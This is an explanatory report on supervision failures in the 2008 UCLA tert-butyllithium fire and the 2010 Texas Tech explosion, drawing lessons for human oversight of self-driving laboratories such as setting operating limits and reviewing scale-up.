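# What laboratory accident investigations teach about human supervision of self-driving laboratories

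## Supervision in laboratories, accident records and closed-loop experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results determine the next choice. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories to search through more combinations of ingredients and conditions than people could test by hand. The idea is older than the name, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. It traces the modern design to Eve, a drug-discovery robot described in 2015.

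The people who run a self-driving laboratory are still responsible for what happens in it, even though they may be away when it happens. Much of what is known about how laboratory supervision fails comes from accidents in ordinary laboratories, where investigators asked who was meant to check the work, what those people saw, and why nobody stopped it. How far their findings apply to a self-driving laboratory depends on which of the checks used in ordinary laboratories are still in place.

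### Who can see the work, and who can stop it

At a university, the principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads a research group, has the main responsibility for the group's hazardous research and its people. Several others have some part in supervision. The table below draws largely on *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates serious chemical accidents. The report examines a detonation that maimed a graduate student in January 2010.

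| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Senior student | The work itself, hour by hour | Their own experiments; a colleague's mostly by persuasion |
| PI | What students bring to meetings, and notebooks if the PI reads them | Any experiment in the group |
| Department chair | Inspection findings and complaints | A great deal on paper, since faculty report to the chair |
| Safety office | The state of the rooms on inspection day | It varies; at Texas Tech in 2010 the office could only advise |
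| Funder | Research plans and yearly progress | The money |

In an academic laboratory, the people who know most about the daily work have the least power over it. The student at the bench knows that today's batch is larger than last week's but has little authority over anyone else, while the funder could end the project but will probably never hear about the batch. Supervision therefore depends on escalation, which means passing a decision up to someone with more knowledge or authority. The student has to recognise when a decision should be passed up, which is hard for the least experienced person involved.

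The upper levels of an organisation can also provide weaker supervision than its chart suggests. A department chair usually runs a research group too, and the CSB saw a potential conflict in one person both enforcing safety rules and working under them. Safety staff cannot know the particular hazards of every project they inspect. The CSB counted 19 federal agencies that together gave academic institutions more than $25.3 billion for research, and not all of them attached safety conditions to the money. Government laboratories and companies have managers and review committees instead of PIs and chairs, but the same two questions apply to them, namely what a person can see and what that person can stop.

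### Why several checks can all fail

Investigators often describe this kind of arrangement with the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the places where it can fail. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next normally stops it, so an accident happens only when holes in several slices line up. The CSB used the model at Texas Tech to look beyond the actions of the student who held the pestle, reasoning that a correction made higher up than the bench may prevent many different accidents instead of just one.

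Adding checks reduces risk most when the checks fail independently. Suppose three people review a plan, each misses a given hazard one time in ten, and their lapses are unrelated. All three will miss it once in a thousand plans (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If two of them sign because they trust the colleague who signed before them, the rate rises back towards one in ten, although the form still carries three signatures. The Swiss cheese diagram does not show this difference, and the CSB noted that its own use of the model did not account for how reliable each layer is or how much each gap matters.

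Reliability is the subject of a second idea, the hierarchy of controls. This is a ranking of safeguards by how little they depend on somebody doing the right thing at the right moment. For a chemist who works with explosives it might run as follows:

1. Elimination: do not make the explosive at all.
2. Substitution: study a less sensitive compound that answers the same question.
3. Engineering controls: work behind a blast shield, or fit an interlock, a device that blocks or stops an operation when a set condition is not met, without a human decision.
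4. Administrative controls: write down a maximum quantity, train people, require a signature.
5. Protective equipment: wear goggles and gloves.

Goggles rank last because they work only if a person picks the right pair and puts them on every time. Human supervision, such as a PI approving plans or a rule that students must ask before they scale up a reaction, is an administrative control and ranks just above them. Keeping "a human in the loop" in an automated laboratory is therefore one of the weaker types of safeguard, and its value depends on what the human can see and stop. Automation can provide a stronger safeguard, since a robot behind a shield keeps hands and faces away from the hazard even when people forget their goggles.

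### A closed-loop experiment, step by step

In a closed-loop experiment, the system repeatedly chooses an experiment, runs it, measures the result and chooses the next one, without a person deciding each step. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-driving laboratory's equipment into automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the two and stores the data.

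A fairly gentle example is the microscopy of Yongtao Liu, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI helps Yongtao Liu build self-driving lab experiments* describes. Liu works with scanning probe microscopes, which feel a surface with a tiny tip. A researcher who uses one by hand sets a condition, measures, adjusts and measures again, often hundreds of times. In Liu's version the cycle goes roughly like this:

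1. Liu and colleagues choose the scientific question and the constraints, for instance which settings the instrument may use.
2. Software moves the tip and takes a measurement.
3. An AI program analyses the result as it arrives.
4. The program picks the next measurement on the basis of all the results so far.
5. The software returns to step 2, and can go on doing so long after the researchers have left.

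Step 4 deserves a closer look, because it replaces a decision that a student used to make. The most widely adopted method, according to Lee and colleagues, is Bayesian optimisation. The software builds a statistical model that gives, for every possible experiment *x*, a predicted result μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). It then scores the candidates. One common score is

a(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*),

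where the number κ sets how strongly the software favours the unknown over the promising. The next experiment is the *x* with the highest score within a permitted set *X*. Hazard appears nowhere in this score. Unless the designers add a term for it, it enters only through *X*, the operating limits: the range of quantities, temperatures, pressures and materials within which people allow the system to work. The software cannot choose an experiment outside *X*, but it can choose a dangerous combination inside *X* that nobody thought to exclude. And the κσ(*x*) term pulls the search towards conditions where the model is least certain, which will often be conditions that no chemist has tried either.

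People have three tasks around this cycle.

*Setting limits* means deciding what *X* contains before the run, ideally after a hazard evaluation, which is an organised analysis of how the work could cause harm. In an ordinary laboratory, a poor limit may still be caught because the person about to weigh out the powder may hesitate. In a closed loop nobody handles the powder, so the limit has to be right when the run starts, or some other safeguard has to catch the mistake.

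*Intervening* means answering an alert, approving a step or stopping the machine during the run. Whether this is realistic depends on speed. Liu points out that a microscope can make decisions in seconds while a new sample can take hours or days to make, so a supervisor could in principle approve every new sample but not every measurement. The opinion article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) recalls Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators to watch for rare, serious failures while they lose the practice they need to deal with them. The article does not measure this effect in laboratories, but the mechanism is plausible and would most affect young scientists who never did the work by hand.

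*Reviewing* comes afterwards, when people decide whether the results are real and whether anything went wrong. In Liu's experience, the most common false discoveries come from measurement noise or instrument faults. His group built a partial safeguard, the Gated Active Learning Framework, which trains the model only on data that fit its assumptions. If the analysis is designed for a signal with one peak and the material produces two, the software sets that result aside for separate review. This would not protect a person from a dangerous reaction, because the software checks the data only after the measurement has taken place.

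Setting limits can prevent an accident, and intervening can cut one short. Reviewing a run can only make later runs safer, and only if someone changes the limits as a result.

### What the accident record contains

The CSB began work in 1998. It looks for root causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot regulate or punish. In its Texas Tech report, the board reported gathering preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001. These included a hydrogen explosion that injured four people at the University of Missouri and a fire that did about $1 million of damage at Southern Illinois University. There was no nationwide system for reporting laboratory accidents at the time.

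Two federal lists now give a partial record of laboratory accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Laboratory Incident Data* runs from January 2001 to July 2018 and covers schools, universities, companies and national laboratories. The CSB compiled it from several sources, including the media. Each entry is a single line with a date, an institution, a place and casualty counts, so it doesn't show who was supervising. The second list, introduced in the agency's *The CSB's Accidental Release Reporting Rule Data* (2022), contains accidental chemical releases that owners and operators have had to report since March 2020. The thresholds are high. *CSB's New Accidental Release Reporting Requirement*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that an injury counts as serious only if it leads to death or admission to hospital, and property damage counts only from $1 million.

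The record therefore overrepresents severe cases. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, falls below all of those thresholds, and laboratories rarely record one voluntarily. At Texas Tech, news of an earlier near miss with 30 grams of explosive never spread beyond the research groups involved. Full investigations are even rarer and focus on the worst events.

The record also lacks a denominator for calculating an accident rate. The CSB cited an estimate of more than 110,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in American academic laboratories, but a headcount does not measure the hours they spent on hazardous work. Dividing the 120 incidents by that estimate would also mean very little because nobody knows how many incidents the CSB never heard about.

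Hindsight is a subtler problem. Investigators know that the powder exploded, so they search backwards for gaps that might explain it, and they usually find some. But inspectors often found safety violations across Texas Tech's 118 chemistry laboratories, and a gap that is common in laboratories without accidents is weak evidence of what caused an accident in one laboratory. Comparing similar laboratories with and without the gap would help, but a single investigation cannot do this. It can establish a mechanism by showing whether a certain check existed and that the work went ahead regardless. Even this often depends on memory. At Texas Tech, the CSB relied mainly on interviews because the students had not dated their notebooks.

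The CSB's future is uncertain. In 2025 President Trump proposed closing it, citing fiscal responsibility and a redefined federal role, according to budget documents quoted in AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). Congress declined and, in a law signed on January 23, 2026, gave the agency $14 million for the fiscal year, $400,000 less than the year before, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). The administration then tried again, requesting $0 in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. The House Appropriations Committee has restored the $14 million in its bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026), but Congress has not finished the 2027 budget. Federal agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires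 on December 11, 2026, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

A shortage of board members may constrain the CSB more than money does. The board should have five members and has two. Both terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. A board with a single member could still approve a budget but could not approve investigation reports or safety recommendations, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026).

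Neither federal list is a register of accidents in self-driving laboratories, and it is unclear whether anyone else keeps a public one. Without one, a shortage of known accidents is little evidence that these laboratories are safe or unsafe. Where the federal reporting rule applies, an accident in a self-driving laboratory would have to meet the same thresholds as any other, and those depend mostly on people getting hurt. A robot that spills solvent in an empty room injures nobody and probably does less than $1 million of damage, so the spill would probably not meet them. Moving people away from the bench makes them safer, but it also removes the injuries that bring accidents to public notice. The operators may know much more than the public does. Liu's control software, for example, logs each automated run as it happens, which is better than an undated notebook, but a log of instrument settings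 would not record who was supposed to be watching.

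## UCLA, 2008: a new worker's competence was assumed

Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), died on January 16, 2009, of burns from a laboratory fire. She had worked there for eleven weeks when the fire happened on December 29, 2008. She was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out of the barrel. The liquid caught fire on her hands and torso. She was wearing a synthetic sweatshirt and no lab coat, and the burns covered about 43% of her body.

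Baudendistel (2009, *Investigation Report*) investigated Sangji's death for Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, and interviewed the people who had hired her, taught her and inspected her lab. Several had reasons to think she could do the work, but none recalled seeing her transfer tert-butyllithium.

### What her supervisors believed and what they checked

Sangji finished her chemistry degree in May 2008 and then spent about four months at Norac Pharma, a chemical company. For new experiments, she first watched her supervisor, then repeated the work with the supervisor present, and after that ran only variations the supervisor had designed or approved. More experienced chemists were always in the laboratory. Norac did not let her experiment independently because she had little experience, and neither Norac nor her undergraduate college had given her pyrophoric reagents, which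 ignite in air, to work with.

Patrick Harran, the PI, took her on at UCLA on October 13. He thought she had more laboratory experience than most people her age. He checked her technique once, on her first day, by watching her run a reaction under inert gas for four or five hours, using a milligram or two of a reagent that does not ignite in air. She did it without difficulty. Harran later said that the techniques for tert-butyllithium were essentially the same. His check was a reasonable test of general care, but it did not test whether she could handle a nearly full syringe of a dangerous reagent.

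Four days after she started, Sangji ran a reaction that needed tert-butyllithium. According to Baudendistel's narrative, Harran assigned it to her. Harran said he had told her to make more starting material when she ran out, and to work with someone experienced before trying anything new. He said that on October 17 he did not know she was running the reaction.

The experienced person was Paul Hurley, a postdoctoral researcher. Harran assumed that Hurley would show Sangji the transfer and never asked him what he had taught her, but Hurley remembered being asked only to help the junior people if they had trouble. Sangji had e-mailed Hurley the day before the reaction to ask for the protocol. Hurley thought he had probably printed out a similar procedure and walked over with it, but he could not recall teaching her the transfer or discussing the hazards. Two colleagues remembered Hurley helping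 her with the reaction, so she probably had some guidance.

UCLA had no written record of any safety training for Sangji. She had started too late for that quarter's general safety course and would have been expected to attend in January, as Kemsley reported in *Learning From UCLA* (2009).

### What the October run showed

The October reaction worked. Sangji's notebook, which Kemsley's magazine obtained through a public records request, gives a crude yield of about 87%. In December she set out to make three times as much.

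| | October 17 | December 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Tert-butyllithium solution | 53.79 ml | 159.5 ml planned |
| Vinyl bromide, the other ingredient | 3.0 ml | 9.0 ml planned |
| Transfer | Method unclear | About 53 ml at a time, in a 60 ml syringe |
| Hurley | In the laboratory next door | Had left UCLA in November |
| What Harran knew that day | Not that she was running it | That she would scale up, but not by how much |

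Harran told UCLA's fire marshals that Sangji had done the procedure successfully about three times before. The university found evidence of one, in October. He could learn little from even that run about how safely she worked, because a yield measures the product in the flask, not how she transferred the reagent. If she also used a 60 ml syringe then, she may have filled it just as dangerously without an accident.

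Hurley's experience gives a rough idea of how little one success proves. He estimated that the plunger became hard to pull in about one transfer in 20. At that rate, a single draw would go smoothly 95% of the time, and three draws in a row about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The second figure is probably too high for December, because a syringe is more likely to stick with repeated use. A stiff plunger is not in itself an accident, but a method with this recurring fault would still usually go smoothly on a single run.

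Harran met Sangji on the morning of the fire, while she was preparing the reaction. He knew about the scale-up, unlike the PI at Texas Tech a year later, whose students increased a batch without consulting anyone senior. Harran told Baudendistel afterwards that the scale was appropriate, but he had never discussed with Sangji how to transfer the reagent, tert-butyllithium. Wei Feng Chen, the colleague working in the same room, had never used it.

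### A check by the wrong standard

Closer supervision by Hurley might not have helped, because his own technique departed from the manufacturer's instructions in several ways. In two bulletins on handling such reagents, the manufacturer, Sigma-Aldrich, calls for a needle one to two feet long, so that the bottle can stay upright in a clamp. Nitrogen pressure should push the liquid into the syringe, since pulling the plunger by hand can cause leaks and gas bubbles. A syringe should generally be used for only one transfer.

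Sangji's needle was about two inches long and could not reach the liquid in an upright bottle, so she had to tilt the bottle or lay it on its side while she worked the plunger. Hurley said he usually left the bottle unclamped, pulled the plunger by hand and reused syringes. He did not believe he had ever read the whole bulletin.

The size of the syringe also mattered. Mark Potyen, a Sigma-Aldrich scientist, told Baudendistel that the usual rule for pyrophoric liquids is to fill a syringe no more than halfway. A 60 ml syringe should hold at most 30 ml, and a 50 ml transfer needs a 100 ml syringe, which exists only in glass. Baudendistel attributed this rule to Sigma-Aldrich's procedures and the scientific literature, although the bulletin passages he quoted do not state it. The rule exists because the plunger of a nearly full syringe is close to the end of the barrel and wobbles, so a slightly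 harder pull can bring it out. Hurley routinely filled syringes to capacity. Harran said that he would normally draw about 40 ml into a 60 ml syringe, and that 50 ml was "pushing it".

Some departures from the bulletins had reasons behind them. Harran told the fire marshals that he avoided pressurising the bottle because the liquid "can jump on you", and another postdoctoral researcher had a similar worry. But the laboratory had no written standard operating procedure (SOP) for the reagent in which people could record such reasons for review. Harran said that chemists in his field pass this knowledge down as "lore". Hurley had pulled the plunger right out of a syringe a few times, apparently never with a pyrophoric liquid, and nothing serious had followed. These near misses might have prompted someone to write a rule about syringe size.

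Baudendistel inferred that Sangji had learned at least some of her methods from Hurley, because those she used in December resembled his. That is plausible, but other chemists Baudendistel interviewed also described plastic syringes as common, so she could have learned parts of the technique elsewhere. It is also uncertain why the plunger came out. Kemsley listed several possibilities, including a syringe that had stuck after an earlier draw and a closed nitrogen supply. Sangji told fire investigators in hospital that she had pulled the plunger too far, which fits an overfilled syringe.

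### The inspection two months earlier

Michael Wheatley, a chemical safety officer at UCLA, inspected Harran's laboratories on October 30, 60 days before the fire. He reported that people there were not wearing eye protection, nitrile gloves or lab coats. Sangji's time card shows that she was at work that day.

UCLA usually gave a PI 30 days to correct such findings. On November 12 Harran asked whether the follow-up meeting could wait until his group had moved out of its crowded temporary rooms, and Wheatley agreed. The group moved in early January. The delay made some sense for the excess solvents, because the temporary rooms had no proper place to store them, but it made no sense for the lab coats.

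Keeping to the 30 days might have changed little, though. William Peck, who managed laboratory safety at UCLA, said that if a PI did not correct a problem, the safety office issued another report. The office had no other regular mechanism, although it could raise a serious case with its director. The director, James Gibson, said that inspectors could close a laboratory over something serious, but he could not recall it happening. Peck counted the most common violations in 2000 and again around 2004, and found the same problems both times, including missing protective equipment. He told Baudendistel that if the professors didn't enforce the rules, nobody did.

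The finding also weakened as it passed from person to person. Wheatley said he had told Andrew Roberts, the graduate student who showed him round, that people had to wear lab coats. Roberts came away believing that coats were optional, and Wheatley later conceded that university policy did not require them. Harran received the written report, was unsure whom it referred to, and did not ask Wheatley. Roberts said Harran saw people without coats and never said anything. Harran said he always reminded them to wear coats, and that Sangji had been wearing one whenever he saw her at work.

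Two other researchers had suffered burns while working without lab coats. One was a graduate student whose shirt caught fire in November 2007, and the other was hurt when a reaction vessel exploded a week before Sangji's fire. Neither accident led to any enforcement.

UCLA's inspectors did not normally review experimental procedures, so the inspection was unlikely to find the dangerous technique. A lab coat would not have kept the plunger in the syringe, but it might have reduced her burns. An ordinary coat offers limited protection, though, and the coat Chen wrapped around her to smother the flames caught fire. Baudendistel considered fire-resistant clothing the minimum for this reagent.

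### UCLA's account and the two state inquiries

UCLA and Harran maintained that Sangji was a capable chemist who had an accident. Kevin Reed, the university's vice chancellor for legal affairs, said she was well trained, had done the experiment safely before and had chosen not to use available protective gear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report faults professor, UCLA in death of lab assistant*. She may well have had access to a coat, since one colleague had seen her wearing one. The claim about her experience is weaker. A UCLA spokesperson said her work history showed familiarity with pyrophoric reagents, but her college adviser and her former employer both told Baudendistel that she had not used them.

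Harran came close to conceding that he had assumed her competence. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*, he described her as experienced and confident, then added, "I underestimated her understanding of the care necessary when working with such materials." He also argued that the inspection and training records had little to do with the accident. He was partly right, because a signed training form would not have corrected a technique that his senior researcher also used.

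Cal/OSHA investigated twice. Its first inquiry ended in May 2009 with four citations, for missing training records, failure to correct unsafe conditions promptly, lack of chemical safety training and lack of protective clothing. It found no wilful violations, and UCLA paid a $31,875 fine. Baudendistel led the second inquiry, which the agency's Bureau of Investigations must carry out after a workplace death. In December 2009, Baudendistel concluded that Harran had knowingly exposed Sangji to a serious and foreseeable risk. Baudendistel recommended charges of involuntary manslaughter and felony violations of the labour code, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012).

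The two inquiries agreed on much of what had gone wrong but differed over what Harran and UCLA knew. They also had different evidence. Baudendistel lists interviews from the first inquiry with Harran, Chen and one other researcher, all on a single day, while he himself questioned Hurley under oath. Without Hurley, the first inquiry could do little to test Harran's statement that senior staff had trained Sangji. Still, "knowingly" is a strong word for a PI who seems to have believed the training had taken place. The case for "knowingly" is stronger on lab coats, because Harran admitted seeing some of his staff without them.

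### How far the law held the supervisor responsible

In December 2011, prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board, the Regents, under a section of the California labour code that makes it a felony to cause an employee's death by wilfully violating a safety standard. They did not charge manslaughter. These were the first criminal charges over an accident in an American academic laboratory. Both the charges and Cal/OSHA's jurisdiction depended on Sangji being an employee, and Cal/OSHA might have had no jurisdiction if she had been a graduate student.

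The Regents settled with the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office in July 2012. Under the *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement*, they accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory and endowed a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name, and prosecutors dropped the charges against them. The agreement required PIs to complete safety training before supervising anyone. If a reaction involving a listed hazardous chemical grew beyond the scale already evaluated, the PI had to review and approve the SOP again.

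Harran's case went on for six more years. In June 2014 he entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which he did not plead guilty but acknowledged his role as Sangji's supervisor, according to a UCLA statement. He agreed to 800 hours of community service and, NBC Los Angeles reported, a $10,000 payment to the burn centre that had treated her. A judge dismissed the case on September 6, 2018, nine months early and over prosecutors' objections, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*.

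No trial decided whether a PI who delegates training without checking it commits a crime, but the prosecution showed that a supervisor can face years of criminal proceedings over it. The university spent almost $4.5 million on legal fees, about 140 times the civil fine, according to Grant's *UC Spent Millions on Lab Death Case*.

### The matching step in a closed loop

In a closed loop, the same failure could occur when people set the operating limits before a run. Suppose a self-driving laboratory makes a small batch with a good yield, and its operators then allow it three times the volume or a more reactive ingredient. The yield is evidence that the chemistry worked, but the operators can't tell from it whether a syringe pump was near the end of its travel or a seal had begun to stick, unless somebody arranged to measure those things. After a good result, the software may even score similar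 experiments higher. Under the rule in the Regents' agreement, which would carry over fairly directly, an approval covers the scale that somebody has evaluated, and a larger one needs a new review. Operators would make a similar mistake if they took an AI agent's correct answers to safety questions as proof that it could run the instruments.

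## Texas Tech, 2010: workers decided for themselves when to ask

On January 7, 2010, Preston Brown, a fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech University, was stirring an explosive powder in a mortar when it detonated. He lost three fingers, and the blast burned his face and perforated his left eye. Brown and a first-year student he was training had made about 10 grams of the powder, probably nickel hydrazine perchlorate. Their principal investigators had meant them to make no more than 100 milligrams, a hundredth as much, and neither knew about the larger batch.

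The PIs were Louisa Hope-Weeks, a chemist, and Brandon Weeks, a chemical engineer. Their groups made and tested explosives so that collaborators could develop ways to detect them, and the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) funded the research. The CSB gives the fullest account of how the PIs supervised the work. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) adds details from police and university records, some of which complicate the CSB's account.

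### A limit passed on by word of mouth

The PIs told some students about the 100 milligram limit and assumed that senior students would tell the newer ones. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams. In the month before the explosion, Brown and his trainee made batches of 50 to 300 milligrams, so some batches exceeded the limit but stayed within what they believed was allowed.

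The students had a practical reason for wanting more. By the CSB's figures, the two heating tests used about 22 milligrams in total, and a drop hammer test, which measures how easily an impact sets off the material, used 15 to 20 milligrams per drop. A 100 milligram batch would leave enough for three to five drops, and the test needs several drops from different heights. Weeks told police that 50 to 100 milligrams was enough for all the usual tests. That may be right, but it left little to spare, and the students expected to need several batches, which might differ from one another. One large batch would avoid the problem, but it did not have to be nearly as large as the one they made, since 10 grams is enough for 500 drops.

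Small amounts of the compound had not exploded on impact when wet with water or hexane, and the students assumed that larger amounts would behave the same way. Brown put about half the batch in the mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the lumps. He took off his goggles when he had finished, then came back to stir it once more. Keith Butler, chief chemist at an ammunition manufacturer, told Kemsley that the lumps might have contained impurities that did not show up in small batches, or a more dangerous crystal form. If so, the earlier tests had been on a different material. Nobody can check, because the explosion and the bomb squad destroyed what the students had made.

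### Asking was up to the student

Neither the laboratory, the department nor the university had a rule for when students should consult a PI. Students could change the temperature of a reaction or make somewhat more of a compound without permission, and they decided for themselves what counted as a small increase. The CSB found that the PIs' involvement in daily work depended heavily on students coming to them for advice.

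A student has to know how scale changes the behaviour of an explosive to see that a tenfold increase needs expert advice, and that is much of what the expert would have told them. The first-year student was relying on Brown, who was senior by years of study but had worked with explosives for only about a year. Brown had prepared by reading the literature on his own, and nobody had trained him to handle explosives or tested what he understood.

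Concerns could also go unreported when somebody did see the danger. A researcher in the laboratory told university investigators that Brown had begun scaling up in June 2009, first to between 1 and 3 grams and then to 5. The researcher told Brown that this was inappropriate, and Brown reportedly replied that things were "just fine". According to Kemsley, the researcher apparently told neither PI. The records do not give a reason, but a university working group acknowledged in 2010 that raising a safety concern carries risks for the person who does it. Young (2010), in *Report of the Working Group on Laboratory Safety*, recommended an ombudsman with enough authority to ask questions and change procedures.

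The CSB's account does not include the June batches and describes a single decision to go from a few hundred milligrams to 10 grams. Both versions can be true if the earlier batches were of other compounds, since the students had been making this one for only about a month. But a jump of more than thirtyfold looks like a lapse of judgement, while going from 5 grams to 10 after months of large batches without an accident looks more like a habit, and no one senior had a routine way of noticing it.

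Weekly group meetings or lab notebooks might have brought the quantity to a PI's attention, but the meetings covered results and rarely the work that had produced them. Hope-Weeks told investigators that she had assumed the students were making the amounts she specified and had never checked. The PIs did not read notebooks consistently, and some students wrote down only new discoveries. Brown filled 14 notebook pages between early September and the explosion, some with seminar notes. One undated entry records a reaction between nickel nitrate and hydrazine, with the figure "10 g". If he wrote it on the day he ran the reaction, even a PI who read notebooks every week would have seen it too late. For a notebook to prevent an accident, a student would have to write down the planned amount and someone else would have to read it before the work began.

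Taylor Eighmy, the university's vice president for research, called Brown careless but also faulted the safety culture of the department and the university. Colleagues described an untidy workspace and unlabelled containers, and one said that Brown carried grams of explosive across campus in a glass vial after being told that metal would be safer. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* (Fukuoka and Furusho, 2022) lists the direct cause as a student exceeding the prescribed limit, but none of the students interviewed had understood that number to be a limit. Brown's carelessness also reflects badly on the supervision, because his colleagues had seen it for months.

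### Two earlier incidents in the same groups

About three years before the explosion, a reaction in the same research groups began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs. The student running it asked another student for help and was advised to take it out of its ice bath. The banging got worse, and she fled. People concluded that she should have stayed nearby to give emergency responders information, but the CSB thought they had missed more important lessons. Nobody had evaluated the hazard beforehand, and she had asked a peer because no rule required her to consult a PI.

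In the other incident, a student confused the units and made 30 grams of a known explosive, three times as much as Brown's later batch. When the student reported the synthesis at a group meeting, the PI asked how much there was, then immediately divided the material into smaller, less hazardous quantities.

The question took a few seconds and may have prevented a serious accident. But the PI asked it only after the student had made the explosive, and the groups did not make asking it a routine. They wrote no procedure about scale and did not report the near miss to anyone outside. Brown was in the laboratory and watched the exchange. He could have concluded that large batches were dangerous, or only that somebody had misread a unit, but he later made 10 grams on purpose.

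### Why nobody above the bench stopped it

Texas Tech's safety inspectors reported violations to the PI and the department chair, but often nobody corrected the violations. The CSB found that the safety office had no authority to shut a laboratory and saw itself as a "consultant". The CSB may have slightly overstated the lack of authority, because Young wrote six months after the explosion that the office could close a laboratory over an immediate risk to "life or limb". That power would have made little difference here, because an inspector is unlikely to be present when a student makes too much of a material.

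Except in emergencies, the safety office had to rely on persuasion. It belonged to the facilities office and reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over professors. The vice president for research and the provost had influence over professors, but nobody had to send these two officials the inspection results. Some PIs felt that reports to the chair were "building a case" against them. They also considered some recommended changes outside their control, because they could not "babysit" their students. No PI can stand beside every student all day, but writing down a limit and asking about amounts once a week would have taken very little time.

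The university's written rules also did not require advance approval for experiments with explosives. Its chemical hygiene plan, the main safety document for laboratories, called for written procedures and advance approval for some health hazards, such as substances that cause cancer, but not for explosion hazards. Texas Tech had modelled the plan on a federal standard concerned mainly with toxic exposure. A separate university procedure on explosives covered training and record-keeping but not approval of experiments. *Changing A Culture* (Casadonte, 2016) reports that the chemistry department's safety committee had never met. Dominick Casadonte, the department's chair at the time of the explosion, said that professors had used membership to fill their service duties.

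DHS funded the Texas Tech research through Northeastern University. The agreements required advance approval of research on human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA, but not for making explosives. Matthew Clark, who directed university programmes at DHS, told Kemsley that the agency had always expected researchers to follow their universities' rules but had never asked them to prove it.

### When a change needs a second opinion

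Chemical companies manage the risks of scale-up with a formal procedure called management of change, which requires someone to review a change to an approved process before anyone makes it. The CSB pointed to the Department of Energy's explosives manual, which requires contractors to apply in writing for an exemption from a safety requirement. An experienced engineer reviews the request, and approval depends on a plan to control any new risk.

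Research does not fit this model easily, because most of the work involves changing things. Students who needed approval for every change would overwhelm their PI and probably start to skip the rule. If they needed it only for significant changes, they would again be deciding for themselves what was significant. The most promising solution is a trigger that takes no judgement to apply, such as a number of milligrams, a temperature or a reagent the group has not used before. James Stine, a former group leader at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described a stricter practice for particularly dangerous materials, in which one worker writes up a proposed reaction and another approved worker reviews it for safety.

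The CSB found no guidance on managing such changes in research laboratories and asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on evaluating hazards. The society's document gives examples of changes that might call for a new hazard analysis and discusses why people overlook them. The CSB judged that the document exceeded its recommendation.

### What changed afterwards

The research programme that included Texas Tech set a maximum of 500 milligrams, following Navy guidelines under which that amount could injure someone but not permanently. Hope-Weeks and Weeks did not accept even that risk and set a limit of 50 milligrams for their own laboratories.

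| Amount of explosive | Milligrams |
|---|---|
| Limit for sensitive explosives in one University of Utah group | 10 |
| Texas Tech groups' limit after the explosion | 50 |
| Their spoken limit before it | 100 |
| What their students thought acceptable | 200–300 |
| Programme-wide limit after the explosion | 500 |
| Brown's batch | About 10,000 |
| The earlier near miss | 30,000 |

The new Texas Tech limit of 50 milligrams makes the students' original problem worse. A batch that size leaves enough for only one hammer drop after the two heating tests, so students need more batches than before and have more reason to exceed the limit. The limit therefore depends more on someone checking that students follow it. Hope-Weeks planned to have her students write a protocol for each experiment, which she and the safety office would review and everyone would sign. DHS required written procedures and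 review by outside experts, who could visit each year and stop work at a laboratory that did not correct its faults. Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice president for research.

These changes took hold slowly. In Texas Tech University's *Report on Laboratory Safety* (2014), internal auditors found that the university had not written to the CSB since May 2012, because the vice president handling this had left and nobody knew who had taken over. Some laboratories had gone more than 18 months without an inspection. The university's chemical hygiene officer now had the power to remove people from a laboratory, but thought PIs or departmental safety officers should do it. Safety staff likewise thought the department or college should decide whether to lock a PI out. The auditors warned that an unsafe laboratory could keep running while people worked out who should close it.

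Things had improved by June 2015, when the CSB closed its two recommendations to the university. The *Recommendations Status Change Summary* describes an online system where people can report near misses, anonymously if they wish, and a named official responsible for making sure someone acts on the reports. Casadonte reported that the university had changed the locks on seriously non-compliant laboratories "2.5 times". In a discussion published by DCHAS (2020), the American Chemical Society's safety division, he said that by 2020 everyone in the department had to pass a safety exam every two years or go unpaid. He also said that the university had not formally tracked what graduate students thought of the changes. There is good evidence that people take the training, but little evidence on whether students now consult their PIs sooner.

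In another explosion, in March 2016, a vial blew up as an undergraduate was collecting a dry powder with a metal spatula. The student was wearing goggles, gloves and a lab coat, was not working alone, and was back in class the next day. According to Texas Tech University's *Oversight In Transcription Of Written Procedures Causes Explosion* (2016), the probable cause was that a step left out when copying a published procedure led to an explosive salt. The university concluded that the researchers should have recognised the risk from the type of reaction. Nobody knew they were making an explosive, so the university's special precautions for explosives were of little use.

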